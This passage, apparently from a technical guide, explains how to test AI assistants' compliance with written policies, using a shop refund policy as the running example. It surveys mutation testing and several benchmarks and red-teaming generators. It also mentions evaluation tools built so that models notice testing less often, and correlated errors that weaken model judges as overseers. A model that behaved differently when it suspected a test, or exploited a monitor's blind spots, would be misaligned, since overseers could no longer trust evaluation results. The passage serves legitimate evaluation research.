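A test that detects a missing rule also detects the negation of any condition in that rule, so the suite can need far fewer tests. For a policy with 20 rules of three conditions each, 20 tests can detect any missing rule and any of the 60 possible negations.

This ordering explains the difference between the two MC/DC suites. Case 1010 detects the loss of the rule on defective items, but not the addition of "and not on final sale" to that rule. Case 1111 detects both. Kuhn's analysis assumes at least two conditions per rule. This rule has only one, but checking the sixteen cases confirms that the same relation holds. Each added condition is a separate fault, however, so case 1111 misses an added time limit.

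The ordering changes with the form of the rule. Dropping a condition from a rule with "and" leads to extra refunds, so only a case the shop should refuse can reveal the change. Dropping "unused" from a rule such as "Refund an item that is unused or defective" takes refunds away, so only a case the shop should grant can reveal it. Kuhn left policies that mix grants and denials for later work. Most prose policies with exceptions mix the two, so a tester should either rewrite them as a list of grants, as the refund formula does, or have a program compute P ⊕ P′ for each mutant.

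### TEXT2NGAC

Mutants can test a checking tool as well as a suite. Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TEXT2NGAC*, describe a system that turns policy sentences into a graph of permissions, prohibitions and related rules. An automatic verifier then looks for problems in the graph, such as a sentence with no matching rule or an action that the graph both allows and forbids. To find out whether the verifier works, the researchers damaged the graphs of four policy documents in eight ways:

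- removing a permission
- adding a permission that no sentence supports
- replacing the permitted action with another
- granting an action that the policy forbids
- reversing the direction of a permission
- turning a permission into a prohibition
- duplicating a permission
- deleting the required response from an obligation

Habib and colleagues created up to 30 mutants of each kind for each document, 918 in all. Their verifier at first caught none of the unsupported permissions, because it derived its tests from the policy sentences and a permission without a sentence had no test. They then required every permission and prohibition to list its source sentences. The verifier caught 855 mutants (93.1%) when only two of the four documents had this fix, and 915 (99.7%) when all four did. The last three mutants altered a permission that the verifier already reported as faulty, so its results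 did not change.

The 99.7% is less impressive than it looks, because Habib and colleagues had designed each operator to trigger one of the verifier's own checks. The unsupported permissions, for instance, had an empty list of source sentences. A real extraction error usually comes from misreading a sentence, so it would have a source and pass that check. The researchers therefore built four more operators from mistakes their system had made, and kept the source sentences attached.

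| Operator based on a real mistake | Mutants caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong type of target, such as a document treated as a group of users | 119 of 120 |
| Action attached to a neighbouring item | 58 of 60 |
| Target replaced by the broader category it belongs to | 11 of 120 |
| Permission mistaken for membership of a category | 117 of 120 |

The verifier missed 91% of the mutants with a broader target. One such mutant gives access to a patient's whole record where the sentence mentions only the ID number. Anyone with access to the record also has access to the number, so every test based on the sentence still passes. The shop would have the same problem if "Refund opened headphones" became "Refund opened electronics". Tests about headphones would all pass, and only a request about another opened device would reveal the error.

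Habib and colleagues also tried a check that flags a permission if it covers more than its source sentence names. It caught 114 of the 120 mutants but also flagged 2.3% to 5.3% of the sound permissions, which a person would have to review.

### Giving the system a changed policy

A tester can calculate all the refund scores above without running the assistant, because the scores compare expected outcomes under two policies. These scores describe the suite and don't measure whether the assistant complies.

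The tester can also change the policy in the assistant's prompt and check whether its behaviour changes to match. Suppose the last sentence now reads "Refund a defective item unless it was on final sale", and a customer asks to return an unworn final-sale jacket with a broken zip (1111). The assistant should now refuse. If it still grants the refund, it may be refunding defective items regardless of the policy, and its correct answer under the original policy is weak evidence that it follows the text.

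Only cases that kill the mutant offline are useful here. An ordinary unworn jacket returned on day 10 gets a refund under both policies, so the assistant's answer can't show which one it followed. The tester should also repeat each case under the original policy, because answers can vary between runs even when the policy stays the same. LEST, described in the last section, instead rewords the requests and leaves the policy unchanged. Changing the policy only works as a test if the system reads its policy at the time of the request. If a company has trained its rules into a model, editing the document won't change the rules the model learned.

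Zhang and colleagues did something similar in the *SafePyramid* benchmark, where models judge which rules a chatbot broke. Each of its 1,000 conversations comes with three policies. The first contains about 16 independent rules. The second keeps those rules and adds exceptions and conditional rules, which can reverse the correct verdict on a rule, bringing the total to about 29. The third has the same structure but uses invented terms, so that a model can't rely on safety information from its training.

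In one conversation, a chatbot breaks a rule by advising a user on using a named person's social media posts without saying that this isn't legal advice. An added exception waives that rule because the user faces a deadline and pressure from an editor, but requires the chatbot to have the user stop until a lawyer has cleared the work. The chatbot doesn't do so, so the correct verdict changes from a violation of the original rule to a violation of the exception.

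The table gives the share of conversations for which a model named exactly the right set of broken rules.

| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditional rules | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.8% | 30.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
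| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The last model is a specialised filter that accepts a custom policy. Its score fell sharply when rules depended on one another, but much of the difficulty was finding the relevant rules. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied the related rules, the filter's score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. GPT-5.5 rose from 35.3% to 51.5% on the same policies, slightly above its 47.8% on independent rules in this format, so it seems to have handled exceptions about as well as independent rules when given the relevant rules. It still scored only 12.1% on policies written in invented terms.

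Each step added many rules at once, so these scores don't measure how often a model changes its verdict when one rule changes. To measure that, a shop should make one change at a time and report the share of affected cases in which the assistant's answer changed correctly.

### Do small changes stand for real errors?

Mutation scores are useful only if real errors resemble the mutants, or if tests that catch the mutants also catch the real errors. In the refund policy, for example, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to assign "refund" or "no refund" to the sixteen kinds of request. A system that gets five kinds right could still treat the other eleven in 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways, all but one of them wrong. Killing a handful of mutants rules out very few of these wrong assignments.

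Experience at Meta supports using mutants to test programs, with some reservations. Foster and colleagues describe ACH, a tool that gives a language model a piece of code, its existing tests and a past privacy fault, and asks for a similar fault. If the existing tests miss the new fault, the model writes a test to catch it. From 10,795 classes, ACH produced 571 such tests. Of these, 277 exercised no new lines, so a tool that kept only tests that improved line coverage would have discarded them.

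Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed for usefulness. Of the tests they rated for relevance, they judged only 36% to be definitely or possibly about privacy, although ACH had modelled every mutant on a privacy fault. The study shows that mutants lead to tests engineers want to keep, but it doesn't measure whether those tests later caught real faults.

Other evidence suggests that simple, rule-based changes miss some of the faults that occur in practice. Kiele and colleagues cite a study in which mutants written by language models had a real-fault detection rate 1.8 times that of rule-based mutants. Similarly, in *TEXT2NGAC*, a verifier caught nearly every fault its designers had invented but missed most of one class taken from real mistakes.

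Language models also don't fully fit the assumption that the programmer is competent and nearly right. Some of their errors look like policy mutants. A model that overlooks an exception to an exception, as in the tests by Simpson and colleagues, acts as if the policy had the wrong precedence. In *SafePyramid*, models often applied an exception after noticing one phrase that seemed to fit, even though other details ruled it out. This resembles dropping a condition from the exception. But GPT-5.5 also sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had only quoted or denied as the chatbot's own view. No change to the policy reproduces that error, because it comes from misreading the conversation.

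A shop can make its mutants more realistic by basing them on failures of its current or previous assistant, much as Meta used past privacy faults. If the assistant once refused to refund a broken kettle because the customer had lost the box, the shop should add the mutant "Refund a defective item in its original packaging", even though the policy never mentions packaging. To kill that mutant, the suite needs a test in which a customer returns a defective item without its box.

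The shop can also have a language model look for gaps in its test suite. Kiele and colleagues gave five models short programs and asked them to add a subtle fault to each, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to confirm that the faults were real. On one benchmark, 87.7% of these faulty programs, or mutants, passed the existing tests and failed a hidden one when the models could see the existing tests and had to write mutants that passed them, compared with 12.2% when the models could not see the tests. On a second benchmark, the figures were 79.1% and 23.0%.

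For a policy, the tester would give the model the text and all the current cases, and ask for a plausible misreading that gives the same outcome on every case. The tester can then use the formula to confirm that the misreading changes the outcome of some other case, which becomes a new test. These mutants shouldn't count towards the mutation score, because the tester asked for ones that survive the suite.

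## Test sets written by language models, compared

Many teams skip the formula and have a language model write the whole test set from the policy. This is quick, and the messages often read well, but it is hard to tell which combinations of conditions two hundred messages cover. Coverage depends partly on how much structure the team gives the model.

### Ways to generate a set

The simplest way to get test cases from a language model is to ask for them directly. Perez and colleagues published an early large-scale example in 2022, a collection of model-written evaluations that tested models for traits such as sycophancy.

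A language model asked directly for test cases can miss part of a rule. Xue, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLM4Fin*, gave GPT-4 a bond-trading rule with two sentences. The first requires orders in multiples of 100,000 yuan, and the second requires a seller to sell any remainder below 100,000 yuan in a single order. GPT-4 wrote cases only for the first sentence, even when a longer prompt asked for detailed cases with equivalence classes and boundary values. When told of the omission, it still struggled to write valid cases for the second sentence.

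The omission also makes one of GPT-4's labels doubtful. GPT-4 marked an order of 90,000 yuan as invalid, but the second sentence seems to let a seller sell a remainder of that size. The set tests the main rule but not its exception, much as the four opening requests leave out the broken toaster. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and probably make this mistake less often.

A larger set helps only if the model sometimes writes the missing case. Suppose 2% of the messages a model writes about the refund policy involve a defective final-sale item, and each message is independent. A set of 20 messages then has a 67% chance of containing no such message, and a set of 200 has a 2% chance.

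Generating cases separately for each rule prevents the model from skipping a whole rule. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) did this with 118 statements from behaviour guidelines published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each statement, GPT-4.1 proposed scenarios, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement, and wrote prompts based on them. It also answered the prompts and scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the scores guided further rounds of writing. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in total, spread across the range of scores. They checked a small random sample by hand.

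This design makes it easy to report coverage per statement, but a statement can contain several duties. OpenAI's statement on imminent harm requires the model to try to prevent it, avoid being judgemental, include a disclaimer and give only generic advice. Twenty prompts may not test each duty, or the conflicts between them. In one example, the judges failed every selected model for explaining how to perform CPR, because the statement allows only generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these failures to the wording of the statement rather than to the models.

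When each company's own model acted as judge, Anthropic's models followed their guidelines in 82% of tests, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. The researchers chose prompts that had produced both good and bad answers from GPT-4.1, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary users encounter violations.

*PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads a prompt, extracts its rules about the output, and writes an inverse of each rule, which describes a violation. The tool then generates tests from both the rules and their inverses. If the shop requires a reason for every refusal, the inverse is a refusal without a reason. A model given this inverse might write a message from a customer who demands "just a yes or no".

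An inverse rule resembles a policy mutant, but a tester can calculate exactly which cases kill a mutant, while the generator has to guess which message will make the system violate the rule. A commercial tool now includes the method. GitHub's *Models CLI now auto-generates test cases and an evaluator* announced a command that follows the same steps and can use a chosen model to generate the expected answers.

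### Agents that build whole conversations

Some failures appear only after several messages. In *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025), a planning agent writes up to five strategies for each behaviour that a custom policy prohibits. The conversations begin with harmless requests and become more challenging over at most seven turns, stopping early if a judge finds a clear violation.

*IntellAgent* (2025) builds conversations that involve several rules at once, using a graph that links rules likely to come up together. This should make the scenarios plausible, but a generator that favours common pairs would write few tests for rare ones, such as an item that is both defective and on final sale. A pairwise array includes the rare pairs too.

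For agents that use tools, *EDGEGEN* counts a test case as valid only if the tools and database allow the response that the policy requires, which may be a refusal.

Testers without access to the policy also don't know what the agent should do. *AdaT²* (2026) criticises an earlier tool, AgentEval, for leaving the expected behaviour to the model that writes the tests. Its own method forms hypotheses that each pair one policy condition with the behaviour expected when it holds, and uses the agent's replies to generate tests near the boundary. But a hypothesis based only on an agent's replies may repeat the agent's misreading of the policy. If an agent always refuses final-sale refunds, its replies would suggest that the policy has no exception for defects, even if it has one. A tester who has the policy should therefore take the expected outcome from its text.

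Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour. It works in four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). In the first, an agent studies a description of the behaviour. The second produces detailed scenarios. In the third, an agent plays the user and any tools in a conversation with the model being tested. In the fourth, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10.

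To validate Bloom, the researchers instructed models to show ten unusual traits, such as flattery, and compared them with the same models without the instruction. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for every trait except self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. The scores from the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations. This correlation may overstate the judge's accuracy on new material, since the researchers had refined its instructions partly in response to that model's mistakes.

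The results also depend on which models run the test. When several models wrote political questions, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4's leaned more towards the Democrats than any other model's. In another experiment, the models played a user talking to a system instructed to become more and more enthusiastic. When GPT-5 played the user, the instructed system scored only about one point higher than the ordinary version, while the gap was about six points with the other models. Gupta and colleagues therefore advise anyone who reports a Bloom score to include the full configuration.

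Bloom is less suitable for testing refund decisions, because they have an objectively correct outcome. It also can't guarantee that two conversations differ in only one detail, so it can't reliably produce the independence pairs that MC/DC requires. The shop could use Bloom to measure whether the assistant pressures customers into accepting store credit, and test the refund rules separately. If the shop doesn't yet know which behaviours to worry about, it could use Petri, a companion tool that explores more freely. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make models less likely to notice they are being tested.

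### Do extracted rules lead to better tests?

Sharma and colleagues compared PromptPex, which extracts rules from a prompt before writing tests, with a baseline generator that skips this step. Both received the whole prompt, and the baseline was told to write diverse, valid and challenging tests. The prompts perform tasks inside software, such as tagging parts of speech or rewriting a sentence. The 2026 revision covers 22 prompts and reports that PromptPex's tests caused more violations than the baseline's on all four models.

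The 2025 version covers only eight prompts but gives exact figures. The table shows the average share of tests that led to a violation.

| Model tested | PromptPex, all tests | Direct request | PromptPex, from rules | PromptPex, from inverse rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 1% | 8% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 13% | 11% | 4% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 28% | 16% | 24% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 51% | 50% | 48% | 56% |

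Tests from inverse rules did better on every model, by 8.5 percentage points on average. The advantage over a direct request is less consistent. Much of it comes from one prompt, which extracts labelled values from a text. Without that prompt, the direct request would have been ahead on Gemma, 11% to 9%. Each test also ran only once per model, so chance could explain the small differences.

A higher violation rate doesn't always mean better tests. In the 2025 version, a language-model judge rated only 73% of the tests that caused a violation as valid inputs for the prompt. GPT-4o both wrote the tests and judged the outputs.

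PromptPex also can't check everything a refund policy requires. Its judge is given the prompt and the output but not the input, so it can detect an explanation where the prompt allows only a tag, but it can't detect a wrong tag. For the same reason, "no refund" would pass as a reply to the customer with the broken toaster. The shop could use PromptPex to check the form of the assistant's replies, but it would still need the formula to check the assistant's decisions.

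The extracted rules can still help a policy's author. Sharma and colleagues report that 89% of them had a basis in the prompt and the rest filled gaps. For example, a prompt for sorting news articles had no instruction for an article that fits two categories. The researchers may not have recalculated the 89% figure for the revised version of the paper, which gives the same number despite covering more prompts and using a different model to extract the rules.

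### Coverage compared with human testers

Xue and colleagues compared their tool, LLM4Fin, with general language models and human testers on five sets of stock-trading rules. LLM4Fin uses two small language models that the researchers trained on annotated financial rules. One finds testable sentences, and the other labels elements such as the price, quantity and trading method. Ordinary algorithms then combine the labelled rules into scenarios, and a constraint solver chooses values for each test case, including boundary values. The suite is therefore specification-based, although language models are used to process the text.

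| Who or what wrote the cases | Average cases per rule set | Scenario coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4Fin | 426 | 91.9% | 7 seconds |
| Expert testers | 68 | 75.2% | 34 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 35 | 49.7% | 19 minutes |
| Graduate students | 30 | 43.5% | 99 minutes |
| ChatGLM, a model specialised in Chinese | 48 | 41.6% | 20 minutes |

LLM4Fin generated about twelve times as many test cases as GPT-4. Some of its lead may come from having more cases, because the experiment did not compare suites of equal size. Setting up LLM4Fin also required annotating 1,331 sentences for training, which took more than eight person-months.

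Scenario coverage gives partial credit. For each scenario, a program finds the test case that matches the most constraints and calculates the share it matches. On a refund policy, a regular-price jacket with a broken zip would match three of the four conditions in case 1111, so it would earn most of the credit even though it can't reveal an absolute ban on final-sale refunds.

On the largest set of rules, Xue and colleagues also ran the cases on the trading system and measured the MC/DC of its code. GPT-4 reached 81.8% with 41 cases, almost the same as the experts' 82.3% with 67. LLM4Fin reached 90.9% with 880. GPT-4, a general model, was much closer to the experts on code coverage than expected from its average scenario coverage. The experiments did not measure how many faults each suite found.

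*From What to How* (2026) concludes that tests designed by more recent models can match human-designed ones on code coverage. DeepSeek-R1 wrote acceptance tests for Java programs from their functional requirements, and the tests reached up to 99% of the classes and 80% of the lines of code. Adding test designs to the prompt raised the share of tests that passed from 95% to 99% but had little effect on coverage. However, a suite can reach every line of a program without testing every combination of conditions, so this result doesn't show that models find the exceptions in a policy.

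Models can also produce compact suites when given an explicit structure to cover. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Large Language Models for Automated Model-Based Test Generation* (2026) compares a language model with GraphWalker, a conventional tool, on diagrams of four systems. The model covered 96.3% of the transitions in an average of 300 steps. GraphWalker covered all of them but needed 524 steps with its faster random strategy and 6,916 with its slower one. For a policy, the missing 3.7% matters more than the saved steps if it contains an exception. However, a program can list the uncovered transitions, and the tester can ask the model for tests that cover them.

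Language models are weaker at testing boundary values. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) gives the example of a date-checking program. The model tended to test day 0, which is invalid, and days from 2 upwards, but not day 1, the boundary between them. In the paper's running example, the tests covered every line and branch but killed only 4% of the mutants.

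*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) measures which boundary values appear in model-written tests of program functions. The tests included about 93% of the relevant true-or-false values, which a model can infer directly from the code, but only 39% of the empty values, 35% of the missing ones and 24% of the negative ones. A model writing tests for the refund policy would probably include day 30, because it appears in the text, but might be less likely to include an order record with no delivery date.

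### POLARIS

POLARIS generates safety tests from policies that prohibit harmful uses of AI. *Inverting the Shield* applies it to 16 usage policies from nine AI companies and to the prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents.

A language model first splits each policy into single prohibitions and translates them into first-order logic, which can express statements about all members of a group. Each translated rule has the form

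∀x, y, …: P(x, y, …) ⇒ Violation(Rᵢ)

P combines conditions on the people, objects and actions involved, and Rᵢ identifies the rule. For "Do not compromise the privacy of others", the conditions are that x is a user, y is a person, p is y's privacy, and x compromises p. An automatic filter then checks that the translated rules are well formed and can be satisfied.

The second step builds a graph from all the rules, with people and objects as nodes and actions as the links between them. POLARIS merges nodes with similar meanings, such as "client" and "user", so that rules from different documents connect. A language model also adds links that the policies don't mention. For example, it might link privacy to medical records and then to unauthorised access.

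POLARIS then takes random walks through the graph. Each walk is eight long and includes two to four actions, so it can combine material from several rules. A language model turns each walk into a request that stays linked to the original rule. One batch of 28,660 requests took 4.9 hours and cost $70.52, or about $2.50 per thousand.

To check the translation, the researchers had a language-model judge compare the logic with the policy text. It accepted 92.06% of the rules on average across 13 policy sources, ranging from 78% to 100%. In a smaller check of 50 clauses, the extracted people and objects exactly matched the labels of two experts 84.7% of the time. The researchers argue that the automatic filter removes the effect of the remaining errors, but a rule that misreads the policy can still be well formed and satisfiable.

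To test whether the logic was necessary, the researchers also gave the original policies to a language model and asked it directly for requests that violated them. Of these requests, 88.9% were on target, compared with 92.9% for the full method, so the logic added a modest four percentage points. The logic also links every request to a rule, which direct prompting does only if the tester asks for it.

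The graph added less. By the paper's loosest measure of similarity, an average of 93.2% of the content of ten existing test sets had a close match among the requests generated without the graph, compared with 94.9% among those generated with it.

### What 100% clause coverage means

POLARIS covered 100% of the clauses in all 13 policy sources. It counts a clause as covered once it has written one request that violates the clause, so a method that generates requests from every rule can reach 100% almost automatically. AirBench, an existing benchmark based on regulations and company policies, covered 100% of the clauses in nine of the sources and at least 87.5% in each of the other four.

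The measure doesn't count exceptions, so a suite for the refund policy could reach 100% without including the broken toaster case. Because every request is supposed to violate a policy, the suite also has no cases in which an exception makes a request acceptable, and a model that refused every request would pass.

POLARIS found more failures than existing test sets on most of the models, but the paper compares total failures, which favours larger sets. On Mistral-7B, one judge counted 13,722 failures for POLARIS and 108 for SORRY-Bench, which has only 440 requests and so could not have reached POLARIS's total. If all 28,660 POLARIS requests were in the test, about 48% of them produced failures, compared with 25% for SORRY-Bench, so POLARIS would lead by a factor of two rather than 127. The paper defends total counts by saying that the aim is to find as many vulnerabilities as possible at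 low cost. That is reasonable for finding failures, but a total count doesn't measure how well each request tests the policy.

The six main target models were old and had at most 8 billion parameters. The appendix adds a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and states that POLARIS had the most failures according to both judges. Its table supports this for only one judge, with 4,389 failures for POLARIS and 1,621 for AirBench. For the other judge, it lists 520 for POLARIS and 1,390 for AirBench. These results don't show how many failures POLARIS would find in a current frontier model.

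### Measuring the coverage of a finished set

A team that already has a model-written set can check what it covers. LEST, for instance, found suitable prompts in an existing benchmark for only 17 of 29 testable safety claims. For the refund policy, the team can record the values of the four conditions in each message and measure the set's coverage as it would for any other suite. Two hundred messages might contain only seven of the sixteen kinds of request.

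*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) proposes an automatic estimate based on how surprising a language model finds a test. If a test checks a particular requirement, drawing the model's attention to that requirement should make the test less surprising. The test covers requirement Rᵢ if

H(T | R with Rᵢ emphasised) − H(T | R) < τ

R is the full set of requirements, H is the model's average uncertainty per token (a word or part of a word) when it reads the test T, and τ is a threshold. This measure could show that no message tests the final-sale ban. Like clause coverage, it would not show which combinations of conditions the messages contain, so it works better as a first check than as a replacement for coding the cases.

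Mutation scores need similar caution. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) finds that, for program tests written by language models, mutation scores correlate at most moderately with the detection of real bugs. It also finds little evidence that the number of tests explains this correlation, in contrast to earlier results for human-written tests. A surviving mutant is still useful because it identifies a specific missing case, even if the overall score is a poor predictor of bug detection.

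### What language models do better

Language models are good at expressing the same facts in different ways. A formula can specify that a product is "defective", but it can't supply a customer's description of the defect, such as a kettle that "clicks off before it boils". In PromptPex's tests, the model used modern subjects for a prompt that imitates Shakespeare and wrote a news item that fitted both technology and business. Tests from the direct-request baseline were more routine, so the instructions also affect how much variety a model produces.

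Language models can also supply a plausible context. Bloom's scenarios describe the user, the setting and the instructions that the tested model has received. These details give the user a reason for writing, which an abstract test case lacks.

Language models may be most useful for suggesting circumstances that nobody listed, such as a customer who received the item as a gift or one who wants to return half of a two-item bundle. As with any new factor, someone has to check whether each circumstance could change the required outcome. Different models produced different kinds of scenarios in the Bloom experiments, so asking more than one will probably produce a wider range of circumstances.

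Language models sometimes write more valid tests than simple rule-based programs do. In Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's access-control experiments, the model-written tests had a much higher pass rate than the rule-based ones for permitted access and a slightly higher rate for refusals. The follow-up, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, reports that the model also handles some complex policies better.

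### Four kinds of suite compared

In the table below, "measured" means that a study or a count on the refund policy supports the entry, and "argued" means that the entry follows from how the method works. A mutation-checked suite is one that a tester has extended until it kills the chosen mutants.

| | Specification-based | Combinatorial | Mutation-checked | LLM-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage that can be stated | Share of rules, conditions or scenarios. Measured: 92% of scenarios for LLM4Fin | Share of combinations of listed factors. Measured: all pairs of five circumstances in nine cases | Share of listed policy changes detected. Measured: from 2/6 to 6/6 for three refund suites | Share of rules with a case, or more if someone codes the cases. Measured: 50% of scenarios for GPT-4 |
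| Validity | Depends on the formula and the wording. Measured: 285 of MANTRA's 703 cases survived checking | Depends on keeping the facts fixed. Measured: all 300 altered questions checked in M3-Test kept their meaning | Argued: no direct gain, because the check compares calculated outcomes and ignores the messages | Measured: 89% of requests on target without POLARIS's logic step, 93% with it |
| Realism | Argued: depends on who writes the messages | Argued: varied, but some mixtures may be odd | Argued: no effect | Argued: natural wording and context |
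| Cost | Measured: 7 seconds per rule set for LLM4Fin, after setup | Measured: 54 written cases for the shop instead of 648 | Argued: low for small policies, because the assistant doesn't have to run | Measured: 19 minutes per rule set for GPT-4 |
| Human labour | Measured: over eight person-months of annotation for LLM4Fin | Argued: choosing factors, values and constraints | Argued: choosing changes and settling ambiguous ones | Argued: little at the start, more to check the cases |

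The entries in a row come from different systems and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the four methods. The only direct comparisons are between specification-based and LLM-written tests, on scenario coverage and time (LLM4Fin), the share of requests on target (POLARIS) and pass rates on access policies. STELLAR compared covering arrays with random choice and a search, but not with a set that a model wrote freely from a policy. None of these studies compares the four kinds of suite on realism or total human labour, or compares the performance of a mutation-checked policy suite with that of an LLM-written one.

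The shop could run a small comparison by giving each method the same policy and the same number of cases. It would then run every suite on several versions of the assistant, each with a known misreading of the policy, such as treating the final-sale ban as absolute. It would compare coverage by counting the misreadings each suite exposes, and validity by counting the correct replies each suite wrongly fails.

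## What a fully covered policy still leaves untested

A test suite can cover every rule, every pair of conditions and every mutant on the tester's list and still have blind spots, which are kinds of failure it can't reveal however many times the tester runs it. Adding cases derived from the same formula doesn't remove them. Blind spots can come from the policy text, the extracted rules, the models used in the process or the coverage measure itself.

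### Situations the policy doesn't mention

Suppose a customer wants to return a jacket she got as a birthday present. The jacket is intact, unworn and regular-price, and her aunt bought it ten days ago. This is case 0110, so the formula gives "refund", but the policy doesn't specify who should get the money. If the assistant pays whoever asks, anyone with the jacket and its order number can collect a refund on somebody else's purchase. If it pays the aunt, she finds out that her niece returned the present. For a Christmas present bought in November, the shop may also want the 30 days to start at Christmas.

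This situation counts as covered in any suite that contains 0110, even if all the customers in the suite bought their items themselves. Mutation analysis is unlikely to help, because the tester makes changes to the policy's sentences and none of them mentions gifts. The gap appears only when staff apply the policy, for example when they have to reverse a payment.

Real requests are the most direct source of missing factors. The shop probably has old emails about gifts, lost receipts and incomplete bundles. Complaints are quicker to read but include only problems that customers noticed, and a recipient who wrongly gets her aunt's money is unlikely to complain. A random sample of all requests avoids this bias and gives a rough estimate of how often the policy omits a fact that matters. If a reviewer reads 200 requests and finds none whose right answer depends on a missing fact, such requests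 probably make up less than about 1.5% of the total, by the same 3/n rule that applies to clean runs.

Experts can contribute most by reviewing the list of conditions and circumstances. The tester can show a returns clerk the four refund conditions and ask what else she would want to know before paying. Open-ended exploration, with a tool such as Petri or with people who play difficult customers, may turn up situations that neither the clerk nor past customers have met. None of these methods produces a coverage percentage, because nobody can list all the missing factors. The shop also has to decide how to handle each new situation before the tester can write a test for it. If the shop decides that gifts qualify only for store credit, the policy gains a fifth condition and the number of abstract cases doubles to 32.

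### Coverage counted against the wrong list

Now suppose the policy text is complete, but the extraction drops the final-sale ban and returns

refund = D ∨ (W ∧ U)

Four cases are enough for full MC/DC of this formula. If no message or order record mentions a final sale, the four could be 0110, 0010, 0100 and 1010 in the original notation. The coverage report shows 100%, but measured against the correct formula, the same cases show the effect of only three of the four conditions and cover 15 of the 24 pairs of values.

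The coverage measure is circular because the test cases come from the extracted rules, and the tester then counts them against those same rules. A mutation score has the same weakness because the faulty formula is one of the earlier mutants.

To find rules that the extraction missed, the tester has to measure coverage against something the extraction did not produce. *MANTRA* records coverage over passages of the manual. An ordinary program divides the manual by its headings and a length limit, so a language model's misreading can't remove a passage from the list. But the whole refund policy would fit into one passage, so a policy that short needs the links from sentences to rules described earlier. Those links would show that the second sentence has no rule. They don't reveal an exception lost from a sentence that still has a rule, so a program can also list every "unless", "except", "only"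 and "in any case" in the text, and a reviewer can look for the part of a rule that corresponds to each.

A second, independent extraction can reveal omissions that no such word signals. Another person or model extracts the rules from the policy text without seeing the first set, and a solver searches for cases where the two formulas differ. If the second extraction is correct, the solver finds 0111, an intact final-sale item returned unused and on time, and a reviewer can read the policy to decide which formula handles it correctly.

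In a longer policy, the overlap between two extractions also lets us estimate how many rules both missed. Suppose one yields 40 rules and the other 38, with 36 in common, for a total of 42 distinct rules. The second extraction includes 36 of the first one's 40, or 90%. If it includes 90% of all the rules, the policy has 38/0.9, or about 42, so almost none are missing from the combined list. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is too low if both extractions tend to miss the same rules, which is a real risk when language models produce both.

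### When models make the same mistakes

The same model may extract the rules, write the test messages and judge the replies. If it treats the final-sale ban as absolute each time, the results will be consistent and no one will have a reason to look for an error.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how an error in one piece of a model's work carries over to the next. They had five models write programs from task descriptions and kept programs with faults that were hard to detect. Each model then wrote tests. Those written in the conversation that contained its faulty program detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for those written in a fresh conversation with only the task description. The gap remained when the models were asked to reason step by step or to check their tests. On one benchmark, even deliberately vague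 descriptions without the faulty program led to better tests than full descriptions with it.

A shop should therefore start each independent extraction in a fresh conversation that contains the policy text and nothing from earlier stages. The model stays the same, though, and even the better setting missed three quarters of these faults.

Using a different model helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models on one leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models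 also tended to share errors with accurate models from other companies.

Legal questions are closer to policy work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote did not show which one.

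Shared errors also affect judges. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Nine judge models marked answers from 39 models without seeing a reference solution. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. In a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Llama model was more accurate, at 51% against 41%. Across all judges, the correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84, where similarity is agreement beyond that expected of two independent models with the same accuracies. Some of this correlation reflects real differences in accuracy, and controlling for them reduced the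 correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

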